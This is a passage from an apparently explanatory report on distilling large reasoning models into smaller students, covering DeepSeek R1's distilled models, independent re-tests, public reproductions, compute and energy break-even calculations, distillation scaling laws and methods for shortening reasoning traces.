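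Size made little difference among the largest students. The Llama 70B student has more than twice as many parameters as the Qwen 32B student, but their scores are within about three points of each other on every test. The smallest students lost far more on some tests than on others. The 7B student kept 95% of R1's score on MATH-500, 70% on the AIME and 57% on LiveCodeBench. The 1.5B student beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics but fell well behind it in science and programming. Its score of 33.8% on GPQA Diamond is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

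A student can recover some of the lost accuracy by answering each question many times. When DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers, the 7B student scored 83.3% on the AIME, above R1's score for a single answer. But if the student's answers are as long as R1's, generating 64 of them takes about 12 times as much computation as generating one answer with R1.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning at 32 billion parameters

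DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could reach the same level by RL, without a teacher. It trained Qwen2.5-32B, the base model of its 32B student, on mathematics, code and science questions with the R1-Zero recipe. The run lasted more than 10,000 steps with 512 answers per step, or over five million answers in total. The table compares the resulting model with the student fine-tuned on 800,000 finished examples.

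| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale RL | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

RL brought the model roughly level with QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, but distillation did better on every test. DeepSeek concluded that distilling a powerful model into a smaller one works very well, while RL on the small model takes enormous compute and may still perform worse. It also concluded that going beyond what existing models can do may still require stronger base models and more RL.

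The experiment supports the first conclusion only for the one RL recipe and scale that DeepSeek tested. That recipe started directly from the base model, without the readable traces that DeepSeek gave R1 in step 1, and a better one might have closed some of the gap. DeepSeek did not report the compute for either side, and the comparison does not count the RL that produced the teacher as part of the student's compute.

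Distillation also did better in independent tests, however. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) re-scored three models that other groups had trained with RL from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model of DeepSeek's 7B student. The RL models scored between 22.7% and 30.7% on the 2024 AIME, while DeepSeek's student scored 52.3%. On the 2025 AIME, the RL models scored 11% or less and the student scored 39.0%. Part of the gap comes from answer length, since the RL models could write only about 4,000 tokens per answer and the student could write 32,000.

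Small models seem to have particular trouble learning long reasoning through RL alone. In DeepSeek's early RL experiments with a 7B model and a 16B mixture-of-experts model, answers grew longer but became repetitive, and AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. A later run on Qwen2-Math-7B worked better, reaching 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. Alibaba had released that base model before o1 came out, so it had not learned long reasoning from reasoning traces on the web. The distilled 7B model scored well over twice as high as the RL-trained one, though it also had a newer base.

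DeepSeek left RL out of the students' training to show what distillation could do alone, but expected adding RL to improve them substantially. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested nine versions of the 1.5B student that other groups had trained with RL. Only one, DeepScaleR, showed clear gains across the tests, scoring 37.0% on the 2024 AIME compared with the original student's 28.7%. Most of the others were statistically indistinguishable from the original student.

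### What the training cost

DeepSeek priced its Nvidia H800 chips at $2 an hour. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU hours ($202,000), making the fine-tuning data took 5,000 ($10,000), and training R1 took 41,000 ($82,000), for a total of 147,000 hours, or $294,000. The data cost a little over one cent per example. DeepSeek needed it for R1 anyway, so the distilled models added no data cost.

The largest omission from the total is the pre-training of DeepSeek-V3-Base. At six operations per active parameter per token, pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about

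6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The total also leaves out trial runs on a smaller model, the 32B RL experiment and the people who wrote and checked data. Nor does it include fine-tuning the students, for which DeepSeek gave no figure. The same rule gives an estimate for the 32B student, assuming three epochs:

6 × 32 billion × 4.3 billion × 3 ≈ 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

That is less than a thousandth of the pre-training compute. Training all six students would have taken about 10²² FLOP, or 0.3% of it. These estimates leave out attention, which adds some compute for long traces, and the pre-training of the Qwen and Llama base models, which Alibaba and Meta had already done.

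The $10,000 and $294,000 figures are therefore misleading as the cost of building a reasoning model from scratch. But the extra cost of a student is small for a company that already has a teacher and can download a base model.

### What each student saves

R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, but the students are dense models, which use all of theirs. Replacing R1 with a student therefore reduces memory use much more than it reduces computation.

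| Student | Arithmetic per token, compared with R1 | Parameters to store, compared with R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 70B | 189% | 10% |
| 32B | 86% | 5% |
| 14B | 38% | 2% |
| 8B | 22% | 1.2% |
| 7B | 19% | 1% |
| 1.5B | 4% | 0.2% |

The 32B student, which comes closest to R1 on the AIME, does nearly as much arithmetic per token as R1 does. The 70B student does almost twice as much as R1 and still scores lower than it on all four tests. Both are useful to someone who can't afford the nine H100s that R1 needs, because either student fits on one H100 at one byte per parameter. They may also be cheaper for a provider with moderate traffic. R1 uses different experts for different tokens, so the chips have to fetch a large share of its 671 billion parameters to serve even a modest batch. A provider that keeps its chips busy with large batches would save little by replacing R1 with the 32B student, and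 the 70B student could cost it more than R1 does.

The 14B student is the largest that does much less arithmetic than R1. It does about 2.6 times less per token, and scores 10 points lower on the AIME and about 12 to 13 points lower on science and programming. The 7B student does five times less and scores 24 points lower on the AIME. So the January 2025 release cut memory with a modest loss of ability, but the large cuts in compute came with a large loss. None of the six students was a mixture-of-experts model, which might have done better on compute.

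These are savings per token, and DeepSeek did not report how many tokens the students write per answer. A 32B student would lose its whole saving in arithmetic if it wrote 16% more tokens than R1, while the 7B student could write about five times as many as R1 before losing its saving. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that longer answers are more often wrong, especially beyond 10,000 tokens. A weak student gets more problems wrong than its teacher, so it probably writes more on hard questions, which would make its saving per answer smaller than its saving per token.

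### Independent tests of the students

Other researchers have obtained AIME scores close to DeepSeek's. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran the four Qwen students 64 times on each problem of the 2024 AIME. From smallest to largest, the students scored 31.2%, 54.4%, 69.2% and 71.8%, all within about two points of DeepSeek's figures. Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten runs for the two smallest and got 28.7% and 52.3%.

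The averaging is essential because a single AIME problem is worth more than three points, and in Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests the standard deviation between runs of the same model was 5 to 15 points. Moving the 7B student to a different computing cluster changed its average by up to 6 points. Zhu and colleagues found differences of up to 3.9 points between versions of the AIME problems that handled diagrams differently. Their GPQA Diamond scores are higher than DeepSeek's, by 5.3 points for the 32B student, but the correct answer was always option A in those runs, and most models did worse when its position was random.

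The 2025 AIME is a fairer test because it took place after DeepSeek had released the models. Zhu and colleagues measured 23.7%, 40.0%, 52.0% and 56.6%, all lower than on the 2024 problems. R1 also dropped, to 70.0% according to figures DeepSeek published later, but its lead over the 32B student grew from about 7 points to about 13. R1's score and the students' scores come from different testers with different settings, but they suggest that the 2024 results overstated how close the students came to R1.

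### Reproductions with public data

R1's licence lets anyone distil from it, as SemiAnalysis notes, and other groups soon used it to write training data of their own. The smallest sets had about 1,000 carefully chosen problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested several of the resulting 7B models under the same conditions:

| 7B model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
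| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (starting point) | none | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 |
| s1.1 | about 1,000 | 19.0 | 21.0 | 80.8 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 20.3 | 18.0 | 84.7 |
| OpenThinker | 114,000 | 30.5 | 26.0 | 88.3 |
| OpenThinker2 | 1 million | 53.0 | 41.0 | 81.6 |
| DeepSeek's 7B student | 800,000 | 52.3 | 39.0 | 94.1 |

Training on a thousand traces nearly tripled the model's score on the 2025 AIME. The traces probably taught the model to use what it already knew at greater length, since so few examples can hardly have taught it much new mathematics. But matching DeepSeek's student took about a thousand times as much data. OpenThinker2 matched it only on the AIME and did worse than its predecessor on MATH-500. Hochlehnert and colleagues read this as a sign that its makers had chosen data to suit particular tests. DeepSeek's student also had an advantage because its base model specialised in mathematics.

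The OpenThinker models come from a project that set out to discover which choices of data matter. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments, most of them by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples and changing one choice at a time. Several results go against common practice:

- Filtering out wrong or poor answers gave no significant improvement over training on everything. DeepSeek had kept only correct answers, and this result suggests that it could have skipped some of the checking.
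- Questions from the best one or two sources worked better than a mixture of 16.
- Sampling 16 answers to each question was about as good as collecting more questions, which makes it much easier to build a large set.
- QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, was a better teacher than R1. Replacing R1 with it raised the students' average scores by 1.9 points with code data and 2.6 with mathematics data, although R1 itself scored 8 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 23 higher on JEEBench, another science test.

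The last finding shows that a developer can't choose a teacher by its test scores alone. It also affects the cost of making training data, since QwQ-32B needs far less memory than R1.

Guha and colleagues combined the best choices into a set of 1.2 million examples, with QwQ-32B as the teacher, and trained OpenThinker3-7B on it. In their tests, this model scored 69.0% on the 2024 AIME and 53.3% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 51.3% and 38.0% for DeepSeek's 7B student. The 2025 result is more convincing because the team did not look at that test while choosing the data. Their reported lead of 20.5 points on GPQA Diamond is less reliable because they measured DeepSeek's student at 33.2%, while DeepSeek had reported 49.1%. With DeepSeek's figure, the lead would be under 5 points.

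An earlier model from the project, OpenThinker2-32B, was the first trained on public reasoning data to match DeepSeek's 32B student, so the reproductions confirm that the original result did not depend on anything hidden in DeepSeek's data. They also show that the 7B student had learned much less than a model of its size could. Better data alone raised AIME scores at that size by more than 15 points, without increasing the computation per token.

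### The May 2025 student and small models since then

On May 29, 2025, DeepSeek released R1-0528, an improved R1, and a new student with 8 billion parameters. According to DeepSeek's statement in LM Studio's *deepseek r1 0528 qwen3 8b* (2025), the company made the student by training the base version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on traces from R1-0528, and the student matched Alibaba's 235-billion-parameter reasoning model on the 2024 AIME. The student runs on a single GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory, according to *Next-Level DeepSeek-R1*.

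An online guide to AI tools, whose page is also called *DeepSeek-R1*, lists the student's scores beside those of Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba had itself distilled from larger models:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-0528 (teacher) | 91.4 | 87.5 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek's 8B student | 86.0 | 76.3 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.0 | 67.3 | 62.0 |
| Original R1 | 79.8 | 70.0 | 71.5 |

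On these figures, a model that does about a fifth of R1's arithmetic per token had overtaken the original R1 at competition mathematics in four months. It had not done so in science, where it trailed its teacher by 20 points and did slightly worse than Qwen3-8B. The mathematics result deserves some caution because it affects estimates of how quickly an expensive capability becomes cheaper. DeepSeek let the models write up to 64,000 tokens and averaged 16 answers per problem. Dataconomy's *DeepSeek R1 0528 Qwen3 8B* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, scored the model at only 63.7% on the 2025 AIME, which is about 13 points lower than DeepSeek's figure and below the original R1.

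GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-priced commercial model, now solves nearly every AIME problem, so the test that separated the students in January 2025 no longer distinguishes strong models. Small open models have improved too. The 8B student from May 2025 had rivalled a model nearly 30 times its size at competition mathematics, but by April 2026 it was about average for its own size. According to Dataconomy, its estimated score on Artificial Analysis's general index was 16, and the median for open models of similar size was 15. The January 2025 students were weaker still, and by late 2026 they are useful mainly as research baselines.

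## When a distilled model repays its cost

DeepSeek could make a student for a tiny fraction of the compute that had gone into pre-training the teacher. Whether the student saves compute overall depends on how much people use it. The break-even volume is the amount of use at which a student's savings equal the one-off cost of making it:

break-even volume = (teacher inference + student training) / saving per answer

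Teacher inference is the compute spent on writing the training text or on scoring the student's own text. The saving per answer follows from the formula for the cost of an answer. With Nₜ and Nₛ for the active parameters of teacher and student, it is

saving per answer = 2 × (Nₜ × teacher's tokens − Nₛ × student's tokens)

Suppose that the teacher writes a training set, the student trains on it once, and both models write answers of the same length in use. Each training token takes 2Nₜ operations to write and 6Nₛ to learn from, and each token in use saves 2(Nₜ − Nₛ). Dividing the cost by the saving gives

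tokens of use per token of training text = (Nₜ + 3Nₛ) / (Nₜ − Nₛ)

A student with 8 billion parameters and a teacher with 32 billion repays its cost after writing 2.3 times as much text as it trained on. If the developer discards half of the teacher's text, the ratio rises to 3.7. With no text discarded, a 20-billion-parameter student would have a ratio of 7.7, because it costs more to train and saves less on each token. A student much smaller than its teacher therefore has to write only a few times as much text as it trained on. Training sets for reasoning often run to billions of tokens, so a public chatbot can easily write enough to repay its cost, but a model used by a single hospital would have difficulty doing so.

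### A 32B teacher and an 8B student

Using an 8B student instead of a 32B teacher saves 2 × 24 billion = 4.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, or 4.8 × 10¹⁴ for an answer of 10,000 tokens. The table uses compute figures from Thinking Machines Lab to compare the company's two methods of reaching about 70% on the 2024 AIME, counting all the fine-tuning.

| Route | Teacher FLOP | Student FLOP | Total FLOP | Break-even tokens | Break-even answers |
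|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 2 million questions (extrapolated) | 4.3 × 10²¹ | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 6.1 × 10²¹ | 130 billion | 13 million |
| Fine-tuning on 400,000, then on-policy distillation | 9.3 × 10²⁰ | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 29 billion | 2.9 million |

The company's figures for 2 million questions are about four times its figures for 400,000, not five times, so they almost certainly cover just the additional 1.6 million. The first row therefore adds the compute for the first 400,000 to them.

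A popular service would reach either break-even volume quickly. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* that demand for popular models can exceed billions of tokens a day. At one billion a day, the on-policy route repays its cost in about a month and the fine-tuning route in a little over four months. Downloading the fine-tuning text, as Thinking Machines did, avoids the cost of writing it and lowers the on-policy route's break-even volume to about 11 billion tokens.

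These volumes are rough, and the totals could easily be off by a third. At the standard rates, the company's figures for the first 400,000 questions would mean about 33,000 tokens per question for the teacher and 20,000 for the student, although both models processed the same text. The saving also assumes that the student replaces a 32B model. Replacing the 8B teacher that the company used would save nothing.

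If the student writes twice as many tokens per answer as the teacher, the saving falls by a third and the break-even volume rises by half. If it writes four times as many, it saves nothing.

The calculation also does not guarantee that the student answers as well as the teacher. Suppose the student solves 70% of the questions, a program can recognise its wrong answers, and the developer sends those questions to the 32B model. The average saving per question then falls from 4.8 × 10¹⁴ to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which raises the break-even volumes to about 21 million and 5 million questions. If nobody can tell which answers are wrong, users get a worse service however many questions the student handles.

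### Costs in dollars, energy and carbon

For a narrow task with short answers, the break-even volume can be very small. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) describes a model that fills in four labels for each radiology report. Labelling 2,000 reports for training cost $4.88 and fine-tuning cost $1.17. Over three years, the model repays that $6 if it labels about 900 reports a year that would otherwise go to GPT-4o at OpenAI's standard price, or 1,900 a year at the half-price batch rate. At the standard price, that is 2,700 reports in total, not many more than the model trained on, as expected from the ratio above when the student costs almost nothing to run. The $6 doesn't include working time, which would probably cost far more than the computing in a project this small.

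Lambert and Luccioni (2026), in *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, measured electricity instead, and their results were much less favourable to distillation. They used a 32B teacher and students with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, from the open OLMo-2 family, on a single H100. As a baseline, they fine-tuned the same students on the answers already in the datasets. Quality is the share of the teacher's score that each student kept, averaged over five tests.

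| Student | Baseline energy (kWh) | Baseline quality | Energy with teacher's text (kWh) | Quality with teacher's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 7.0 | 0.69 | 16.7 | 0.71 |
| 7B | 19.5 | 0.90 | 28.3 | 0.79 |
| 13B | 34.6 | 0.99 | 40.7 | 0.85 |

Generating the teacher's text took 10.6 kWh regardless of student size, so it accounted for most of the energy used to produce the smallest student. The distilled students finished training sooner. Counting only the training energy this saved, the same teacher text has to train about 11 students at 1B, six at 7B, or two or three at 13B before distillation uses less energy than the baseline.

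The baseline in this experiment had an advantage because the mathematics and code datasets already contained reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger teacher whose energy use was not included in the total. The training text was also limited to 1,024 tokens per example, far shorter than a typical reasoning trace. The experiment is therefore better evidence for reusing good text than against distillation.

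Lambert and Luccioni also estimated that running a model takes 0.68 joules per token at 7B and 1.44 at 13B. If a distilled 7B student could replace an existing 13B model, it would save as much energy as the 28.3 kWh used to produce it after about 134 million tokens. However, none of the distilled students was good enough to replace a larger baseline model, so they could not achieve this saving.

How a provider serves a model can change the break-even point even more. In *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?*, Attieh, Mickus and colleagues (2026) measured the carbon footprint of small translation models, including all of the teacher's training in each student's footprint. When the models translated one sentence at a time, the students' savings offset that footprint fairly early. Batching requests delayed the break-even point by several orders of magnitude. For English to Icelandic,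 a student with 16 million parameters broke even after 285 million to 1.2 billion tokens, depending on the batch size, and one with 65 million parameters after 1.1 to 3.7 billion. Batching also made the teacher more efficient, so using the student instead saved less carbon per token. Counting operations can't reveal this effect, because the arithmetic per token is the same at every batch size.

### The distillation scaling law

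The break-even formula requires the student's quality as an input, which a scaling law predicts from the model's size and amount of training. For *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Dan Busbridge and colleagues at Apple trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. Each student learned to match its teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The team measured quality by cross-entropy loss on web text that the models had not seen, where lower is better.

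In words, a student's loss equals the teacher's loss plus a gap, and the gap shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text. In symbols:

Lₛ = Lₜ + Lₜ^(−c₀) × [1 + (Lₜ / (d₁ × L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/Nₛ^α + B/Dₛ^β)^γ

Lₛ and Lₜ are the student's and teacher's losses, Nₛ is the student's parameter count, and Dₛ is the number of tokens the student trains on. L₀ is the loss the same student would reach on the same amount of text without a teacher. The remaining letters are positive constants fitted to the experiments.

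The last bracket approaches zero as the student gets more parameters and training text, so the student's loss approaches the teacher's. The factors before it describe how hard the teacher is to imitate, and they grow as the teacher improves. A better teacher therefore lowers the first term but increases the difference between the two losses. Past some point, improving the teacher makes the student worse, an effect called the capacity gap. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. The law predicted the students' losses to within about 1%, including for stronger models than those used to fit it.

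Who has to pay for the teacher decides whether distillation is worthwhile. Leaving out attention, which the paper includes, the compute is

FLOP ≈ 6NₛDₛ + a × 2NₜDₛ + b × 6NₜDₜ

The first term is the compute for training the student, the second for running the teacher over the student's text, and the third for training the teacher on Dₜ tokens. The switch a is 1 if the project's compute must cover running the teacher and 0 otherwise, and b is the same switch for training the teacher. The example uses a 3B student trained on 100 billion tokens and a 7B teacher trained on 140 billion. The last column shows how much text the student could have trained on with the same compute and no teacher.

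| Compute counted | When it applies | Total FLOP | Text without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student only | Someone has already stored the teacher's probabilities | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 100 billion tokens |
| Student and running the teacher | The teacher exists for other reasons | 3.2 × 10²¹ | 178 billion |
| Student and training the teacher | A new teacher, with stored probabilities reused by many students | 7.7 × 10²¹ | 427 billion |
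| All three | A new teacher for a single student | 9.1 × 10²¹ | 504 billion |

If the teacher already exists, distillation gives a lower loss than ordinary training at modest compute budgets, because the teacher's probabilities give the student more information per token than the text alone. With enough compute, ordinary training reaches the same loss, because a teacher speeds up learning but doesn't change what a model of a given size can represent. Larger students need more training to reach that limit, so distillation keeps its advantage up to a higher budget.

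If the project must also train the teacher, ordinary training gives a lower loss than distillation except at very large budgets, where the results are about equal. In the illustration, training a teacher for one student uses compute that could have trained the student on five times as much text. Splitting the teacher's training compute among ten students lowers the total per student from 9.1 × 10²¹ to 3.8 × 10²¹ FLOP.

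The paper reports that distillation saves a quarter of the compute for a student with 500 million parameters and half for one with 10 billion, each at a particular target loss. It gives these figures for the case that counts all three costs, which contradicts its main finding. They probably belong to the case where the teacher already exists and the project only has to run it.

The break-even point for DeepSeek's 7B student depends heavily on which computation is counted. Generating the training text took at least 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, counting only the text DeepSeek kept, and three epochs of training would have taken about 5.4 × 10²⁰. The student uses about 6 × 10¹⁰ fewer FLOP per token than R1, so it breaks even after about 14 billion tokens. If DeepSeek had pre-trained its base model only for this student, the break-even point would be 55 trillion tokens. DeepSeek wanted R1 anyway, so the lower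 figure is the relevant one for its decision.

The law was fitted to pre-training on web text, which differs in several ways from the setting of reasoning models. According to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), the law applies to distillation on existing reference text. The Apple team expected its broad findings to hold for students trained on sampled answers, such as DeepSeek's, but did not test this. Most of the team's models also scored close to chance on a test of school mathematics, so the experiments provide almost no information about reasoning.

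The cost accounting applies to reasoning traces because it is only arithmetic, but the fitted constants do not carry over. The finding that ordinary training eventually catches up with distillation is also doubtful for reasoning, because it assumes plenty of suitable text, and people have published few long, explicit reasoning traces. The usual way to train a reasoning model without a teacher is RL, and DeepSeek and the Qwen team both got worse results on small models with RL than with distillation.

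### Training a small model for longer

A developer who wants a cheap model can also train a small one on a much larger amount of ordinary text. The usual rule, from a 2022 DeepMind study, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. This gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Training on more tokens than this is called overtraining.

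Sardana and colleagues worked out how far to take it. For a target loss and an expected number of tokens in use, D_use, they chose the number of parameters N and training tokens D that minimise

lifetime compute = 6ND + 2N × D_use

A developer who wants the quality of a standard 13B model and expects 2 trillion tokens of use can cut lifetime compute by 17% by training a 7B model for longer instead. For the quality of a standard 30B model and 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice is a 13.6B model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which reduces lifetime compute by 28%. At 100 billion tokens of use, there is little to gain, because the best replacement for a standard 7B model is still a 6B model.

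The team also trained 47 models with up to 6 billion parameters to see whether small models stop improving with more training. Loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter in the smallest, 150-million-parameter model, and at up to 1,000 in larger ones. It fell more slowly than a law fitted to ordinary amounts of training predicts, so the calculated savings may be too high in extreme cases.

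The case for small models is stronger when the model answers each question many times. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) includes the compute used for repeated attempts and finds that the best model is much smaller and more heavily trained than the standard guide recommends. Such models remain the better choice after fine-tuning.

Overtraining needs no teacher, but it has to happen during pre-training, before anyone knows how much use the model will get. A developer can distil later, once there is a model worth copying and evidence of demand. The two methods also work well together. DeepSeek built its Llama students on models from the Llama 3 generation, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter for an 8B model. The student's owner benefits from the compute others have already used to train both the base model and the teacher.

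Developers can also distill more cheaply by training a larger student on short answers instead of a smaller one on long reasoning traces. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one teacher, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, answer the same questions with its reasoning mode on and off, then trained students with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on each set of answers. At equal size, students trained on the traces usually scored higher. On open-ended mathematics, a 3B student trained on traces scored 55.4%, while a 14B student trained on short answers scored 53.6%.

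At equal compute, short answers mostly beat reasoning traces, because the traces were 5 to 20 times longer. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7B student trained on short answers roughly matched a 3B student trained on traces, and used a fifth of the training compute. Compute at inference also matters, since a 3B model that writes ten times as many tokens as a 14B model uses about twice as much per answer. Traces gave better results for the compute only on open-ended tasks and with students of 7B parameters or more. Even there, the developer could cut training compute and keep most of the gain by training on short answers first and using traces for only the last quarter of the examples.

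### Choosing a teacher on a fixed budget

With a fixed budget, an expensive teacher leaves less compute for everything else. If the teacher scores every token on which the student trains, the number of tokens a budget C can buy is

Dₛ = C / (6Nₛ + 2Nₜ)

For the same compute, a 3B student can train on about five times as many tokens from a 7B teacher as from a 70B one. *Distillation Scaling Laws* finds that when a project has to run the teacher but not train it, the best teacher is a small one trained for a very long time, since it is strong for the compute needed to run it. If a project can store and reuse the teacher's probabilities but has to train the teacher itself, the long training is no longer worthwhile, and a teacher trained in the standard way is better. The ideal teacher also gets stronger as the compute budget grows, because a student needs a lot of training to benefit from a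 very good one.

For written solutions, a smaller teacher can make more attempts at each problem with the same compute. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) compared training data for competition mathematics from Google's Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B. At equal compute, the 9B model can write three solutions for every one from the 27B model. In the larger of two trials, the team generated 30 solutions per problem with the smaller model and 10 with the larger, and kept those with the correct final answer. The smaller model solved 6% more of the problems at least once and produced more than twice as many distinct correct solutions per problem. However, in the team's manual check, its solutions reached the right answer through faulty reasoning 7 percentage points more often.

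The students did better with the weaker model's data, by about 6% in relative terms for a separate 7B student and 4% for the 27B model. The 27B model thus learned more from the solutions of the smaller model in its family than from its own. When both teachers wrote the same number of solutions, the stronger teacher's gave better results, so the benefit came from quantity. The students trained on the weaker model's data used faulty reasoning no more often than the others.

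The difference was larger with Google's commercial models. Gemini 1.5 Flash cost $0.30 per million output tokens and Gemini 1.5 Pro $10.50, so matching them on price rather than compute gave 35 Flash solutions for each Pro solution. Students trained on the Flash data did between 11% and 32% better in relative terms. They did better even with only five Flash solutions for each Pro solution, at about a seventh of the cost.

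Much of this advantage depends on being able to check answers. Without known answers, data from Gemma2-27B was slightly better than data from the 9B model, though Flash's data still beat Pro's. Results on programming were mixed. The models also predate o1 and wrote short solutions, and the calculation assumes that both teachers' answers are similar in length, which is often untrue of reasoning models.

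Later tests with reasoning traces confirm that the strongest teacher is often not worth its price, but they don't support always choosing the cheapest. *OpenThoughts* had already found QwQ-32B a better teacher than R1. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) compared many teacher-student pairs and found that teachers with 235 and 671 billion parameters often did worse than QwQ-32B. But a 4B reasoning model could be too weak to teach a 14B student, and traces from OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models often worked poorly, perhaps because their style was unfamiliar to the students. The paper found no simple rule for matching teachers to students by size or family. A developer would have to try several teachers on a small sample, which costs little compared with generating the full training set.

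On-policy distillation follows a more regular pattern, at least within one family of models. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, paired five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in all 25 combinations, after training each teacher with RL on mathematics. Larger teachers helped only up to about the student's own size. The 0.5B student reached 40.8% with a 3B teacher but 37.7% with a 14B one. Their fitted law for the share of problems that the student still gets wrong is

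student's error = 0.97 × Nₛ^(−0.30) × Nₜ^0.27 × (teacher's error)^0.95

with parameters in billions and Nₜ never counted as larger than Nₛ. If two teachers have the same score and one is half the size of the other, the smaller one leaves the student with about 17% fewer errors, as long as neither is larger than the student. It also costs half as much to run.

Smaller teachers usually score lower, which matters more for large students. The 14B student reached 77.7% with the smallest teacher, well above that teacher's own score. With a teacher of its own size, it reached 87.3%. A lab that trains one small model with RL can use it to improve every larger model in the family at little cost. But for a large model that will serve billions of tokens, the lab would probably still want the better teacher, because it pays for the teacher only once and every user would notice the ten-point difference.

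## Training models to reason in fewer tokens

A student can also cost less to run than its teacher, even if it is no smaller, by generating fewer tokens before it answers. Ordinary distillation doesn't bring this saving, because a student trained on long reasoning traces learns to produce long traces.

*Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) fine-tuned two copies of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, one on correct traces from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B and the other on correct traces from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Both students got 86.6% of a broad set of test questions right, but the student trained on Qwen traces averaged 1,814 tokens per answer and the one trained on gpt-oss traces averaged 924, because gpt-oss writes traces about half as long. Long reasoning is also hard to switch off after training. One student in *NaturalThoughts* (2025), trained on full traces, still averaged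 5,134 tokens when instructed not to think.

To save more than that, a developer has to train the student to skip some of the reasoning.

### Training on final answers alone

A few months before o1 came out, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to skip written reasoning entirely, in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*. The title uses psychologists' names for slow, deliberate thought (System 2) and quick, automatic thought (System 1). The team, at Meta, used Llama-2-70B-chat as both teacher and student. The model first answered each question several times by a slow method, such as rephrasing the question or writing a chain of thought. The team kept only the questions on which the answers agreed, then fine-tuned the model to give the final answer without the working.

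| Task | Direct answers | Slow method | After training | Tokens, slow method | Tokens, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% | 42 | 26 |
| Tracking coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% | 112 | 50 |
| Trivia with a misleading hint | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% | 147 | 56 |
| Judging which of two replies is better | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% | 2,118 | 4 |
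| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% | 270 | 18 |

Training worked best on the task of judging replies. The slow method scored each reply on several criteria in separate calls. After training, the model agreed with human judges more often while writing only four tokens. Some of the gains did not require the slow method. On the letter task, training on the model's own direct answers, filtered in the same way, raised accuracy to 69.5%.

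The training failed on school arithmetic, where the trained model did no better than the original model answering without any working. About 43% of the arithmetic answers it trained on were wrong, which could explain the failure, but Griot and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they trained a much stronger model on correct answers. Their 9B student scored 31.9% on school-level mathematics when trained on answers alone, against 94.3% when trained on full traces. The gap was much smaller in grade-school science, at 91.1% against 94.5%.

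Those figures come from LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. When the team trained all the parameters on answers alone, the student kept writing until it hit the 8,192-token limit on nearly every question, so it cost more to run than the student trained on full traces. *NaturalThoughts* reports a better tradeoff on general reasoning questions, with answers 27 times shorter and accuracy 4.6% lower.

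### Training on shortened traces

A milder method keeps the reasoning but condenses it. Griot and colleagues collected about 283,000 correct traces from each teacher and instructed a second model to rewrite them, keeping the essential steps. Llama-3.3-70B cut the Qwen teacher's traces to 14% of their length, and the smaller Ministral-3-14B cut them to 9%. As a control, the team truncated the original traces to the length of the Ministral versions. The table shows results for the 9B student, trained with LoRA and the Qwen teacher.

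| Training text | Mathematics | Science | Medicine | All tests | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full traces | 94.3% | 94.5% | 75.5% | 86.2% | 1,827 |
| Rewritten by Llama 70B | 90.4% | 92.8% | 71.5% | 83.0% | 223 |
| Rewritten by Ministral 14B | 88.9% | 93.2% | 69.5% | 81.5% | 168 |
| Chopped off | 61.2% | 93.8% | 71.8% | 82.6% | 483 |

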